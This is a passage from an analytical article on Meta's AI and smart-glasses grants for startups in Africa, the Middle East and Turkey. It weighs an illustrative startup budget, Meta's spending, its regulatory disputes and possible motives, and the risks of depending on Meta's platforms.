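What an award can fund depends mostly on salaries. The budget below is for the Mombasa startup, and its prices are illustrative assumptions, except for the US price of the glasses.

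| Item | Assumption | Cost for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers | $2,000 a month each | $48,000 |
| A part-time tester | $500 a month | $6,000 |
| Computing | $500 a month | $6,000 |
| Swahili speech data | 200 hours at $50 an hour, including checking | $10,000 |
| Five pairs of glasses | $299 each | $1,500 |
| Rent, travel, legal fees and tax | One sum for everything | $8,500 |
| Total | | $80,000 |

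On this budget, $25,000 would last less than four months, enough to build a prototype and try it with a few users. With $100,000, the team would have 15 months, enough to also record its own speech data, fix what the first testers disliked and look for a hospital or charity to buy the app. The $5,000 prizes from Meta's academies would last about three weeks.

If the two developers are the founders and live on savings, the cost falls to $32,000 and a $25,000 award lasts nine months. Many startups begin this way, but it favours founders whose families can support them. The same award would buy far less work in the Emirates than in Kenya. In Dubai, where a developer might cost $6,000 a month, a team with two paid developers would need $176,000 and the award would last seven weeks.

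Computing is a small part of this budget because the team adapts existing models. A team training a large model would spend much more on computing, which may be why LINGUA Africa offered model builders as much in computing credits as in cash. Free computing would save the Mombasa team only $6,000 of the $80,000, so it has little reason to choose credits over a smaller offer of cash.

### Two and a half minutes of Meta's spending

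Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported in October. This covers long-lasting purchases such as data centres and chips. At the upper figure, Meta would spend the grant's $700,000 roughly every two and a half minutes.

The comparison suggests that the grant is a low priority within Meta. The sum is too small to need a senior executive's attention, and Meta could multiply it by ten without investors noticing. The comparison doesn't measure what the money is worth to a founder, since a $50,000 award pays for the same seven and a half months in Mombasa whoever gives it.

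Data centres and grants serve different purposes, so Meta's American glasses grants are a fairer comparison. Those grants came to $1,875,000 for a country of about 345 million people, while the seven AMET countries get $700,000 for about 600 million people. Meta gave the United States almost five times as much per person, surely in part because Americans can buy the glasses and people in most of the seven countries can't.

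### Developers, advertisers and goodwill

Most obviously, Meta could gain apps. A device becomes more useful when other people build for it, and outside developers know about needs that engineers in California may never hear of. Their work is also cheap for Meta, whose median employee earned roughly $400,000 in 2024. The entire fund is less than two such employees earn in a year. Split among 28 teams, it might produce 28 experiments with the glasses. Most would probably fail, but Meta would learn something about what people in Cairo or Lagos want from the glasses.

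This explanation is weakest on timing, because Meta sells the glasses in only two of the seven countries, and new apps can't do much for sales in the other five soon. Meta may be preparing to sell there, or it may care more about developers getting used to its AI models. It may also want to be known for supporting local startups. The public record doesn't show which of these reasons mattered most.

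The learning hub could bring in money more directly, because small businesses are potential advertisers. If 1% of the hub's five million learners each started spending $10 a month on Facebook or Instagram ads, Meta would take in $6 million a year, more than eight times the grant. There is no evidence that Meta designed the hub to sell ads, but its academy in Kenya gave the winners advertising credits, and a good course on selling online would naturally mention the platforms that customers use.

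### Standing with governments

Meta's public policy staff, whose job includes dealing with governments, are visibly involved in these programmes. Sherry Dzinerova, a director of public policy for the AMET region, spoke for the company when it announced the five $20,000 awards to African projects at a United Nations General Assembly event in 2025, TechRound reported. Government bodies have also partnered with Meta on its African accelerator and its South African academy.

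This is reasonable evidence that Meta sees a connection between its grants and its relations with governments, but not that it expects favours. A programme that needs a ministry's cooperation fits naturally in a policy department, and many large companies organise their social programmes this way.

Meta has reasons to want goodwill in the region. In July 2024, Nigeria's competition and consumer protection authority fined it $220 million, more than 300 times the AMET grant, largely over how it handled WhatsApp users' data. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. Nigeria's data protection commission fined Meta another $32.8 million in February 2025. Meta challenged that fine in court before the two sides moved towards a settlement that October.

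In Kenya, Meta's main disputes are in the courts. Former content moderators, who reviewed violent and sexual posts for Facebook, sued over their working conditions and dismissal. The Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that Kenyan courts could hear their cases against Meta. In April 2025, the High Court also agreed to hear a case alleging that Facebook's algorithms had spread hatred during the war in northern Ethiopia. Goodwill at a ministry would do little to help Meta in either dispute if the judges are independent.

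The dates are weak evidence of Meta's motive. Meta launched the Llama Impact Grants in 2023, after Nigeria had begun the investigation that led to the fine but before the fine was imposed. The AMET grant also covers seven countries, most of which have no dispute of this size with the company.

Research from the United States shows that corporate giving can follow political interests. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and Trebbi, 2020) found that when a member of Congress joined a committee that mattered to a large American company, the company's charitable foundation tended to give more to charities in that member's district. Bertrand and colleagues estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, an amount equal to about a third of what companies spend on federal lobbying.

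By the same estimate, more than 90% of the giving has no political explanation of this kind. The study also covers donations to charities in a country where each politician has a district and committee assignments, which makes the pattern easy to detect. Meta's grant is for startups in seven very different political systems, including an absolute monarchy. If Meta publishes the winners, journalists could check whether any have ties to officials who decide cases about the company. But with at most a few dozen winners, one such tie could easily be a coincidence.

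### Dependence on one supplier

A grant that favours Meta's tools may leave a startup dependent on a company that can change its rules. Meta has already done so on WhatsApp, where several of its earlier grantees reach their users. In October 2025, it announced new terms for the app's business service that barred general-purpose AI chatbots from January 2026. Companies could keep their customer service bots, but a startup whose whole product was a WhatsApp chatbot had three months to find out whether the ban applied to it.

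Meta can point out that its Llama models are free to use and adapt, as TechRound noted. A startup that has downloaded one can keep running it even if Meta never releases another. This argument is weak for the glasses, which need Meta's app and approval.

The experience of Vambo AI, one of Meta's 2025 grantees, suggests that a small grant need not tie a startup to Meta. Google's *A scalable, real-world future* lists Vambo among the startups in Google's African accelerator. A company that sells translation can probably switch AI models without its customers noticing, but a startup whose product exists only on Meta's glasses would find it much harder to leave Meta.

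The Mombasa team could protect itself by making the reading app work with an ordinary phone camera first and treating the glasses as an extra. That would take some engineering time, and judges looking for a showpiece might like the project less. But the app would still have users if Meta changed the toolkit or never brought the glasses to Kenya.

### Publicity at low cost

Meta got headlines from Johannesburg to Istanbul for the price of a few awards. The winning founders will get some of that attention too, and a little-known startup may need it more than Meta does. Announcing the 2025 winners, Dzinerova praised their "spirit of innovation and impact" and looked forward to the change they would bring to their communities. Meta's general case for the programme would be more convincing with figures on what the winners achieved.

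A wish for publicity could affect who gets the money, though it doesn't make the money less useful. A film about a blind man whose glasses read him a letter from his daughter would be more moving than one about software that helps a wholesaler in Kano keep track of unpaid invoices, even though the software might create more jobs.
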